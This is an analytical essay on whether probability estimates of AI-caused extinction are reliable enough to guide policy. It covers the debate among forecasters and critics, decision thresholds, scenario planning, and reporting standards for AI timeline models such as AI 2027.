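Astronomers can deduce the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates of the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, depend on much less certain assumptions, and they concern when AI will arrive rather than whether humans will lose control of it.

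That leaves judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. For instance, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to trust. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million scored forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than a perfect forecaster. (If the two answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still more than anyone could manage.)

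### What a government owes the people it restricts

Governments often act on poor evidence, so unreliability alone would not rule out using these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, owes an explanation to the people it restricts. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open releases of AI models. The government would have to persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a probability that the forecasters themselves cannot justify.

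The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as an aid to companies and other private decision-makers. They also accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on these. They think lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for job losses, need less justification. In the new introduction, they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

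The principle about freedom is harder to apply than it seems, because governments also have to justify letting some people put others at risk. Someone who fears a new AI model could object that the state is letting a company risk her life because officials believe the danger is negligible, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the freedom to develop AI as the default, but the principle alone does not justify that default.

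Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted policies that also do good if it is high. They partly answer the objection in a footnote, arguing that because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions, people who want restrictions must defend their numbers, including against the charge that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. This argument puts the burden of proof on those people but provides no evidence that the risk is low.

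### The case for stating numbers

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, but in words. "Negligible" is a claim about probability, and a survey of 23 NATO officers showed that people understand such words very differently. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times what they would accept from an optimist. They take this as evidence that numbers mislead policymakers, but if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

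Hickman also argues that numbers are useful when there is no obvious reference class. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, before Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, some press articles predicted no invasion, and readers had no clear way to combine them with the official warnings. This is a strong argument for forecasting wars, where news arrives daily and the outcome is known within months, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, where neither is true.

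Another of her examples supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "almost impossible" and "very unlikely" instead of giving numbers.

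Scott Alexander made a more general defence earlier in 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that percentages are more precise than words. "Unlikely" covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing by 2050, but a space agency may want to act differently in each case. He also argues that skilled forecasters are good at finding probabilities. If the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, he says, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better in the long run than one who picks a number at random. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event.

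Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities, but they disagree with him about whether anyone's probability of extinction from AI is good enough to act on. The Samotsvety example does not help with that question, because people trust the 17% based on the team's record with similar questions.

### What a decision implies about the risk

Lifland and Kokotajlo also defend the use of uncertain forecasts against titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 model, who had argued that people should not base life decisions on models without strong theory or evidence behind them. Lifland replied with the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. An applicant might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before she graduates and decide to go anyway. If she instead refused to give a number and ignored AGI as too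 speculative, she would be acting as if it were far away. Avoiding all such commitments because the future is uncertain would mean acting as if AGI might be close.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since a career is a private decision. But a government that does nothing about AI is also making a choice. Whether a government acts or not, its choice doesn't imply a full forecast, only a judgment that the risk is above or below the level at which action would be worthwhile.

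The level is easy to find in a simple case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs 1 and halves the risk of a catastrophe in which society would lose 200. If p is the risk without the measure:

expected saving = 0.5 × p × 200 = 100p

The measure pays for itself if p is above 1%.

| Risk without the measure | Expected loss without it | Cost plus expected loss with it | Net gain from the measure |
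|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.38% | 0.76 | 1.38 | −0.62 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 17% | 34 | 18 | 16 |

If the experts disagree but all their estimates fall between 2% and 17%, the government should buy the measure, and more research to narrow the range would not change the decision. A range of 0.1% to 10% does not settle the decision, and neither do the tournament's results. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is too low to justify the measure, the AI experts' median of 3% is high enough, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates includes the threshold. Whether unreliable probabilities are useful therefore depends partly on the cost of the policy. At a cost of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.05%, and every estimate from 0.1% to 10% would justify buying the measure.

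A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* objects that a decision-maker who can halve a risk gains nothing from being told that the risk is 27.45%. This is right if halving the risk has no downside, or if every serious estimate is well above the level at which acting is worthwhile. Otherwise the decision-maker still has to know whether the risk is above that level.

The calculation also assumes that the measure halves the risk. If it removes only a tenth, the threshold rises to 5%, and even the range from 2% to 17% is no longer enough to decide whether to adopt the measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can define the risk "without the measure". For climate change, analysts can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI companies, however, work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want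 products that follow instructions. A stated p(doom) already includes guesses about this work and about what governments will do, and forecasters rarely separate those guesses from the rest of the estimate.

### Whether ignorance should be one number

Narrow ranges are rare in this field, so it matters how to choose when the range is wide. Alexander would reduce the range to one number. He argues that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, as they should for a fair coin, a coin that may be biased either way, or an unknown process with two possible results. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He adds that nobody is that ignorant about AI. People know, for example, that most technologies do not destroy the world, which should lower the figure considerably.

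The 50% is open to challenge even as a statement of total ignorance, because it depends on how one counts the possibilities. If all possibilities get equal weight, the probability that AI destroys the world is a half when the only alternative is "it doesn't", but a third when the alternatives are "damages" and "leaves unharmed". The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg call Alexander's use of 50% "insane" in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*.

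Alexander's answer leaves out a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can calculate the chances, as with a fair coin, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they have no basis for doing so. Many economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. A government given a forecast of "5%" cannot tell whether it faces risk or uncertainty.

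Bayesians answer the claim that probability cannot represent ignorance by pointing to how a forecast responds to evidence. A coin known to be fair and a coin that might have any bias, with equal weight on each, both start with a 50% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 92%, for the other. The forecaster's distribution therefore represents her ignorance, but a single reported number does not. This is a good reply, but it requires forecasters to report more than they usually do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability may call for different policies. They think AI forecasts do badly on two of the factors that matter, the evidence behind the estimate and the range of reasonable opinion about it.

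In another approach, the decision-maker keeps every probability that the evidence does not exclude and chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. If these probabilities range from 0.1% to 10%, the worst expected cost is 11 if the government buys the measure and 20 if it does not, so it buys. This rule does not require weighting the probabilities within the range, which is its main attraction when nobody can defend any particular weights. A Bayesian, who has to assign weights, would buy the measure if she gave the 10% estimate more than one chance in eleven of being right and the remaining chance to the 0.1% estimate.

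The difficulty is then deciding what belongs in the set. For a protective measure like this one, only the highest estimate counts, so one very worried expert can determine the policy. A sceptic can also determine it by adding the possibility that the measure backfires. If the measure might raise the risk by half instead of halving it, its worst expected loss is 1 + 0.15 × 200 = 31, and the rule now rejects it. This addition is not far-fetched, since Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would backfire.

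Bayesians also object that the worst-case rule can make people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One ticket pays 100 for heads and another pays 100 for tails. The rule values each ticket at 20, so someone offered the tickets one at a time for 40 each would refuse both, even though the pair would cost 80 and always pay 100. She would accept if she considered the two offers together. A set that runs from 0% to 100% has a worse problem. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of zero or one, so someone who starts with that set can never rule out either extreme.

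A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply to titotal defended the worst-case rule as protection against being fooled, including by one's own reasoning. The commenter still thought it better to build a probabilistic model than to have none, since a model can narrow the set. Lohn (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arguing that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but that policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability.

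### Rejecting far-future credences altogether

Masrani and Chugg think that neither a number nor a range is worth having without data behind it. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani discusses the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from the expert community's view that AI has about a one-in-two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%, and a third expert shouting that it is more than a thousand times greater than one half. He says nobody has learned anything from this exchange, because people could defend any number this way. He wants data or simulations to constrain the probabilities, but does not object to Bayesian statistics, which is his own research field.

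Bayesians answer that something does constrain these probabilities. The third expert's figure is above 100%, so it is not a probability. The other two figures imply different expectations about how fast AI will improve, which people can compare with what happens. This comparison works fairly well for the arrival of AI, the subject of Ord's estimate, but badly for extinction, where most of the disagreement in the tournament concerned events after AGI arrives.

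In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg objects to using tiny credences in moral calculations. Chugg quotes a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who assume that a quadrillion people will live in the future and that $1 billion in grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. A $10,000 donation then saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the donation would still save 1,000 lives in expectation, compared with about three if it went to a malaria charity that saves one life per $3,500. Chugg complains that one person could believe in a reduction of 5% and another in 10⁻¹⁹%, and no evidence could decide between them. If the smaller number undermined the conclusion, someone could restore it by assuming more future people.

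One commenter answered that forecasters' track records on other questions are evidence about whose numbers to trust, and that people who refuse to use numbers still act on their intuitions, which are harder to check. The commenter conceded that calibration tests may mean little once probabilities fall to around one in a thousand. This is a large concession because the calculation Chugg quotes uses a probability of one in 100,000. Chugg grants that the malaria and AI estimates differ only in degree. A Bayesian can accept his criticism up to this point by giving less weight to estimates based on less data. His criticism still applies to people who compare the two figures as if they were equally reliable.

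Masrani also denies that people need probabilities to make decisions. Alexander imagined a president who hears that an alien spacecraft will land within a day and refuses to decide anything because he has no model of such events. In Alexander's view, a president who alerts the army but not the banana plantations has judged what is probable. Masrani says a real president would think of several options, invite criticism of each, and keep the one that survives. But the obvious criticism of alerting the plantations is that it would achieve nothing, which is itself a judgement about what is likely to happen.

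Masrani is more persuasive when he points out that an expected-value calculation can compare options only once somebody has thought of them. When a friend could not decide whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave instead. Similarly, the government in the earlier example might do better to look for a cheaper measure than to argue about whether the risk is above 1%.

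His most technical objection concerns the expected value of the whole future. Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, uses the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the sum is about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the sum is about 0.35, and the terms can be reordered to give any other total. No order is the right one, so the game has no expected value. Any action that might lead to the game has no expected value either, including ordering a pizza if there is any chance of playing the game afterwards. Masrani concludes that probabilities are tools to use where they have proved useful, as with dice and party guests, and that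 nobody has shown that they are useful a billion years ahead.

Some supporters of longtermism accept the first half of this argument. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence supports a distribution for the value of the future that has no expected value, and he proposes an extension of expected value theory that can still rank options. Others reply that a forecaster can ask a question with only two answers, such as whether humanity will die out before 2100. This second reply is enough for policy, because the break-even calculation uses a fixed loss of 200 and works whether or not the value of the next billion years is defined. It fails only if someone replaces the 200 with the value of everything that could ever happen.

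### Planning for scenarios

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising policy around a date or a probability. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would matter enormously and takes years to prepare for. A widely quoted probability can also be irrelevant to a policy decision, even when it is correct.

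Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but it left out what the company needed to know, which was whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs mainly if it arrives late. For policies that depend on timing, they want governments to name in advance the events that would prompt them to reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own,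 or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much.

Robust decision-making is a more formal version of this approach. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures. In the earlier example, they would report that the measure fails if the risk is below 1%. They could also compare the possible mistakes. Buying the measure when the risk is 0.1% wastes 0.9, while refusing it when the risk is 10% loses 9, so a government that wants to limit its worst mistake would buy the measure.

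Choosing which futures to plan for still requires judging how likely they are. Planners leave out an alien invasion because they think it too unlikely, so calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough forecast. Lifland makes a similar point about advice to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. If extreme uncertainty means giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, there is only a 2% chance that it arrives within 20 years, and most people could ignore it. They could not ignore it if extreme uncertainty means taking the heads of AI companies at least somewhat seriously.

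Policies that do well in every scenario also tend to be cheap and uncontroversial. Few people object to hiring more experts, but a halt to AI development would be very harmful in some futures and might prevent a catastrophe in others, and listing the futures does not show which matter more. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that preparing too much can also do harm. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source development and prevent research whose benefits nobody will be able to measure. Dividing a budget between AI, pandemics and asteroids raises the same problem, since all three are plausible scenarios and listing them does not show how much money each should get.

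Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then. Waiting for clearer evidence before taking the expensive steps is sensible if AGI is decades away, but it could leave a government with nothing in place if the company heads are right. A government deciding how long to wait therefore has to rely on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, even if it ignores every estimate of p(doom).

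## Standards for building and reporting a forecast

A government that relies on an arrival forecast has to decide whether to trust it years before anyone can score it. Until then, officials can judge it only by how the forecasters built it and what they disclosed. Several other fields have written standards for both.

### What other fields require

EPIFORGE 2020 is a checklist of 19 things to report about an epidemic forecast. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the items were chosen. In late 2019, a panel of modellers and people who use models rated each proposed item from 1 to 10 in three rounds of emails. Items that averaged at least 8 stayed on the list, those that averaged below 5 came off, and a meeting in January 2020 settled the rest.

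The checklist asks forecasters to define the exact outcome, say whether they made the forecast before or after the outcome occurred, and justify how far ahead they look. It also asks them to explain how they measured accuracy, compare their model with a simpler one, publish their data and code or explain why they can't, and put a dated version number on their results. Pollett and colleagues define a forecast as a statement about what will happen, and a projection as a statement about what would happen under certain assumptions. By that definition, the AI Futures Project's recent dates are projections, because they assume no government interferes.

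EPIFORGE covers how a forecast is reported, not how it is made, so a forecast can satisfy all 19 items and still be badly wrong. But outsiders can apply it. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, used it to score studies on nine criteria worth up to two points each. Studies with fewer than 10 points were rated "low" and those with more than 15 "very high". Anyone could grade AI forecasts in the same way, but forecasters would be free to ignore the grades. Many medical journals require a completed checklist with each paper, which has improved reporting, but most AI forecasts appear on blogs, forums and research groups' own websites, where no journal can require one.

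The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, also limits what its authors may claim. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to be less precise when they know less. It also tells them to separate the probability of an outcome from their confidence in the finding, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Words for probability have fixed meanings: "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

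| What the authors can establish | What they may report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | How much evidence there is and how far it agrees |
| Whether a quantity will rise or fall | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | The probability, if confidence in it is high |
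| A whole distribution | The distribution and its tails, if confidence in it is high |

Forecasts of human extinction from AI probably belong in the first row, so an IPCC author would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" where AI forecasters write "5%". The guidance also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, whereas Scott Alexander thinks someone with no knowledge should say 50%.

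These rules, if applied strictly, would leave officials without a probability for the outcome they may worry about most, and they need at least a rough one to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. A forecaster could instead report a probability together with ratings of the evidence and agreement behind it, for example "3%, limited evidence, low agreement". This departs from the IPCC's practice, but it would supply some of what Narayanan and Kapoor found missing from AI forecasts.

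Two other IPCC rules would apply unchanged to AI forecasts. Authors must give a "traceable account" of the evidence and judgement behind each finding. The guidance also suggests that they write down their own estimates before group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. However, according to *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), critics found that authors had applied the framework inconsistently, and the IPCC had not updated it in ten years.

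In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) ask modellers to vary every uncertain part of a model at once, keep it no more complex than necessary, disclose the values and interests behind it, avoid false precision, and admit what nobody knows. One of their examples is a forecast of 510,000 British deaths from COVID-19 if the government did nothing. When its modellers varied only one input, the forecast ranged from 410,000 to 550,000.

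Another example is a model of the risk from burying radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but one crucial input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by three orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Model has an about equally uncertain input, the time horizon an AI needs to replace a company's coders, and extra detail elsewhere in the model cannot make up for not knowing it.

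### Simulating from the prior

A forecaster can test her assumptions before looking at any data by running a prior predictive check. She draws a value for each unknown from her prior, runs the model, and repeats this many times to see whether the simulated histories are believable. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) points out that experts often find simulated data much easier to judge than the prior. It recommends choosing a summary of the data, deciding which values would be too extreme to expect often, and checking how many simulations produce them.

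The AI 2027 curve, on which the time horizon becomes infinite after T₀/a months, shows why this helps. Suppose a forecaster sets the first doubling time, T₀, to 4.5 months. She has no strong view about a, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, so she gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 20%. In 81% of her simulations, a is above 3.75%, so the horizon becomes infinite within ten years. If she finds this hard to believe, she should change the prior. Capping a at 10% lowers the figure to 63%, so her arbitrary upper limit matters, as it did for climate sensitivity.

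*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends that a prior leave some probability for data that would be extreme but plausible. It suggests looking through many simulated datasets, one after another.

Simulated data can also expose mistakes in the code. The forecaster generates data from parameter values she has chosen, then checks whether her program recovers those values from the data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) distinguishes verification, which typically uses simulated data, from checking a model against real observations. Both are necessary, because a program can correctly implement a false theory. If a model has no data to fit, its builders can work out a few results by hand and compare them with the program's output. A hand calculation of the speed of research halfway through a run would have revealed the bug in the AI 2027 code.

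### Backcasts and held-out data

A forecaster can backcast by running her model backwards from today, or by starting it at an earlier date using only what people knew then. She should compare both growth rates and levels with the historical record, because von Foerster's equation still seemed to fit population size long after growth had begun to slow.

A model's good match to past data is fairly weak evidence that the model is right, because the forecaster already knew the past when she built it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that a wrong model can pass a check against the data by overfitting, which means following the observations so closely that it reproduces their noise.

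In March 2026, METR used held-out data to compare ways of calculating time horizons. Its tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model and each family, the analyst removed the model's attempts at the whole family, fitted a curve to its other results and predicted the missing ones. Removing one task at a time would have made the test too easy, because very similar tasks would have stayed in the data.

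In the test, a curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information. Saltelli and colleagues would expect the simpler method to predict better.

However, this shows only how well a curve predicts results on other tasks. To test a forecast of future AI, the forecaster has to fit the curve to older models, check its predictions against the newest ones, and repeat this with several cut-off dates. She should test a constant doubling time the same way. If her curve does not predict better, the test gives no reason to prefer it over the simpler one.

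### Comparing model structures

Several structures may pass these tests and still give different dates. The forecaster should then report the date from each and show how much of her uncertainty comes from the choice between them:

total variance = average variance within structures + variance between their means

In the LessWrong analysis of METR's data, for example, the linear curve reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and the quadratic curve in December 2029. If the distributions are roughly normal, their 95% intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.9 years. With equal weight on the two curves, the average variance within them is 0.6 squared years and the variance between them is 1.7. The choice of curve accounts for nearly three quarters of the total variance, so someone who saw only one curve would miss most of the uncertainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues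 warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

### Splitting the variance among the inputs

The forecaster can also find out which inputs matter most within one structure. In a model like Cotra's, the waiting time is a gap, measured in orders of magnitude of computation, divided by a growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

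ln(waiting time) = ln(gap) − ln(growth rate)

The variances of independent quantities add, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. If the logarithms have standard deviations of 0.5 for the gap and 0.2 for the growth rate, then:

variance of ln(waiting time) = 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29

The gap accounts for 0.25/0.29, or 86%, of the variance in the logarithm of the wait, and the growth rate accounts for the other 14%. Suppose the median wait is 12 years and both inputs have lognormal distributions. The 80% interval then runs from 6 to 24 years. Learning the exact growth rate would narrow it only slightly, to between 6.3 and 22.8 years, while learning the exact gap would narrow it to between 9.3 and 15.5 years. Research on the gap would therefore be much more useful, if it could succeed.

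These shares are called Sobol' indices. An input's index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) defends them because they give "importance" a clear meaning that a modeller can explain in plain English.

For a larger model, the forecaster runs thousands of simulations in which all the inputs vary at once. She sorts the runs by one input, groups those with nearly equal values, and averages the output in each group. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is approximately that input's index. If the output in the example is measured in years instead of logarithms, the index is 84% for the gap and 12% for the growth rate. The remainder comes from their interaction, because an error in the gap shifts the result by more years when growth is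 slow.

Changing one input at a time, as Pindyck prefers, makes each effect easy to see but misses interactions. On the AI 2027 curve, doubling T₀ delays the singularity by 45 months, and so does halving a, but doing both delays it by 135 months. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed sensitivity analyses in many fields. Of the 18 papers in economics and finance, eight changed one input at a time and five varied the inputs together. Sixteen of the 18 used nonlinear models, in which interactions are common.

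The indices also depend on the uncertainty the forecaster assigns to each input. An input entered as a single number gets an index of zero, however wrong that number is. Cotra's long-run growth rate for effective computation turned out to be 0.95 too low on the logarithmic scale, nearly five times the 0.2 in the example. If the growth rate had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the gap's, each input would account for half the variance.

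Inputs may also be correlated. Algorithms seem to improve faster when the target is harder, so a high growth rate may go with a large gap. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the example falls from 0.29 to 0.19, and there is no longer a unique way to divide it among the inputs. Finally, if AGI may never arrive, the waiting time has no finite variance, so the forecaster has to analyse something else, such as whether AGI arrives by 2035.

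### Independent validation

Forecasters who run all these checks can still overlook their own mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI forecasts get the outside scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. Independent researchers would rebuild influential models such as Cotra's, find out which inputs affect the predicted date most, and look for scenarios in which the forecasts fail. Others would build competing models with different structures and keep a record comparing their assumptions. The reviewers should be independent of the organisations whose future they forecast, and should work in universities, civil society and government so that the effort does not depend on one institution.

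The review also proposes forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would show which kinds of forecaster do best, although according to the review, nobody has worked out how to use such scores to weight forecasts of distant events.

According to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or find errors in their code. This is slightly too harsh, since titotal did much of this for AI 2027, though only after publication and without anyone having arranged it in advance. Independence is also difficult in such a small field. For example, the RAND review discusses forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo and thanks both for their feedback.

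Readers should also look up the review's citations before relying on them. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, corrected and revised it. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers in the drafts. Each author then checked every reference, but the review's discussion of calibration still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts without mentioning the error that Grace found in it.

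### A short list of requirements

The following list draws on these standards and on faults in published AI forecasts. None of the documents above contains all of it.

| Requirement | What to publish | Fault it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A resolvable definition | The event, deadline and conditions, and who decides whether it happened | AI Impacts survey: the general extinction question has no deadline |
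| Stated mass on "never" | The probability that the event never happens, or not by the last date considered | Forecasting Research Institute: the 2050 median leaves out a 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 |
| Priors beside posteriors | The distributions before and after the data, on the same scale | AI 2027: the 45% on a superexponential curve came from judgement |
| Code that matches the write-up | The code, with a few results that readers can work out from the text | AI 2027: the code used ranges that forecasters had entered instead of the fitted curve |
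| Structural alternatives | The result under at least one other structure, and the weight on each | Roodman: the 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output stays finite assumes that the equation is right |
| Dated interim predictions | Predictions for the next year or two, with a date stamp | Cotra: algorithms improved about 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold |

Some of these forecasters had already disclosed the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, published the 80% chance of AGI by 2100, so it would only have to put that figure next to the date.

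Interim predictions are most useful where rival assumptions lead to different results. The computation needed to match a given AI model would fall by a factor of 1.7 in two years at Cotra's rate, and by a factor of nine at a rate of threefold per year. Measurements of algorithmic progress are rough, but critics could have tested a difference that large by 2022.

### Whether strict standards would silence rough models

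Rough models are often useful because other people can correct them. If a rule had kept Cotra's draft report and the AI 2027 model private until someone validated them, outsiders could not have found their errors. Long reviews would also suit the field poorly, since the AI Futures Project revises its dates several times a year. Small groups might stop publishing. Forecasts from AI companies, which can handle the paperwork but have a commercial interest in the answer, might then get more attention.

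A demanding standard could also encourage needless complexity. Saltelli and colleagues report that a simple HIV model focused on promiscuity proved more reliable than a more complex one based on how often people have sex. They want full disclosure and say they are not calling for an end to quantification. Similarly, under EPIFORGE, researchers who cannot publish their code and data can give a reason instead. Researchers with a rough model could meet a standard like this by saying which checks nobody has done.

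Most of the items on this list take little effort. A definition, a probability for "never" and a few dated predictions take up perhaps a page, and a forecaster needs the first two to produce a meaningful distribution anyway. If her model already uses priors, she can show them by adding a line to a graph. Publishing code takes almost no effort, although checking that it matches the text takes real work. Even that checking can be inexpensive, as the AI Futures Project's small payments to its two critics showed.

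Testing a different model structure takes more work if it requires building a new model, but a partial test can be quick, such as replacing the superexponential curve in the AI Futures Model with an exponential one. Full replication by an independent team takes the most work, and it would be unreasonable to require it for a blog post. A government that wants to base a costly or restrictive policy on a particular model could pay for the replication.

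Clear definitions and dated predictions take little effort to provide, but they make a forecaster's mistakes easier to see, and some forecasters may leave them out for that reason. Readers can give less weight to a forecast that omits them without an explanation, even if the model behind it is sophisticated.
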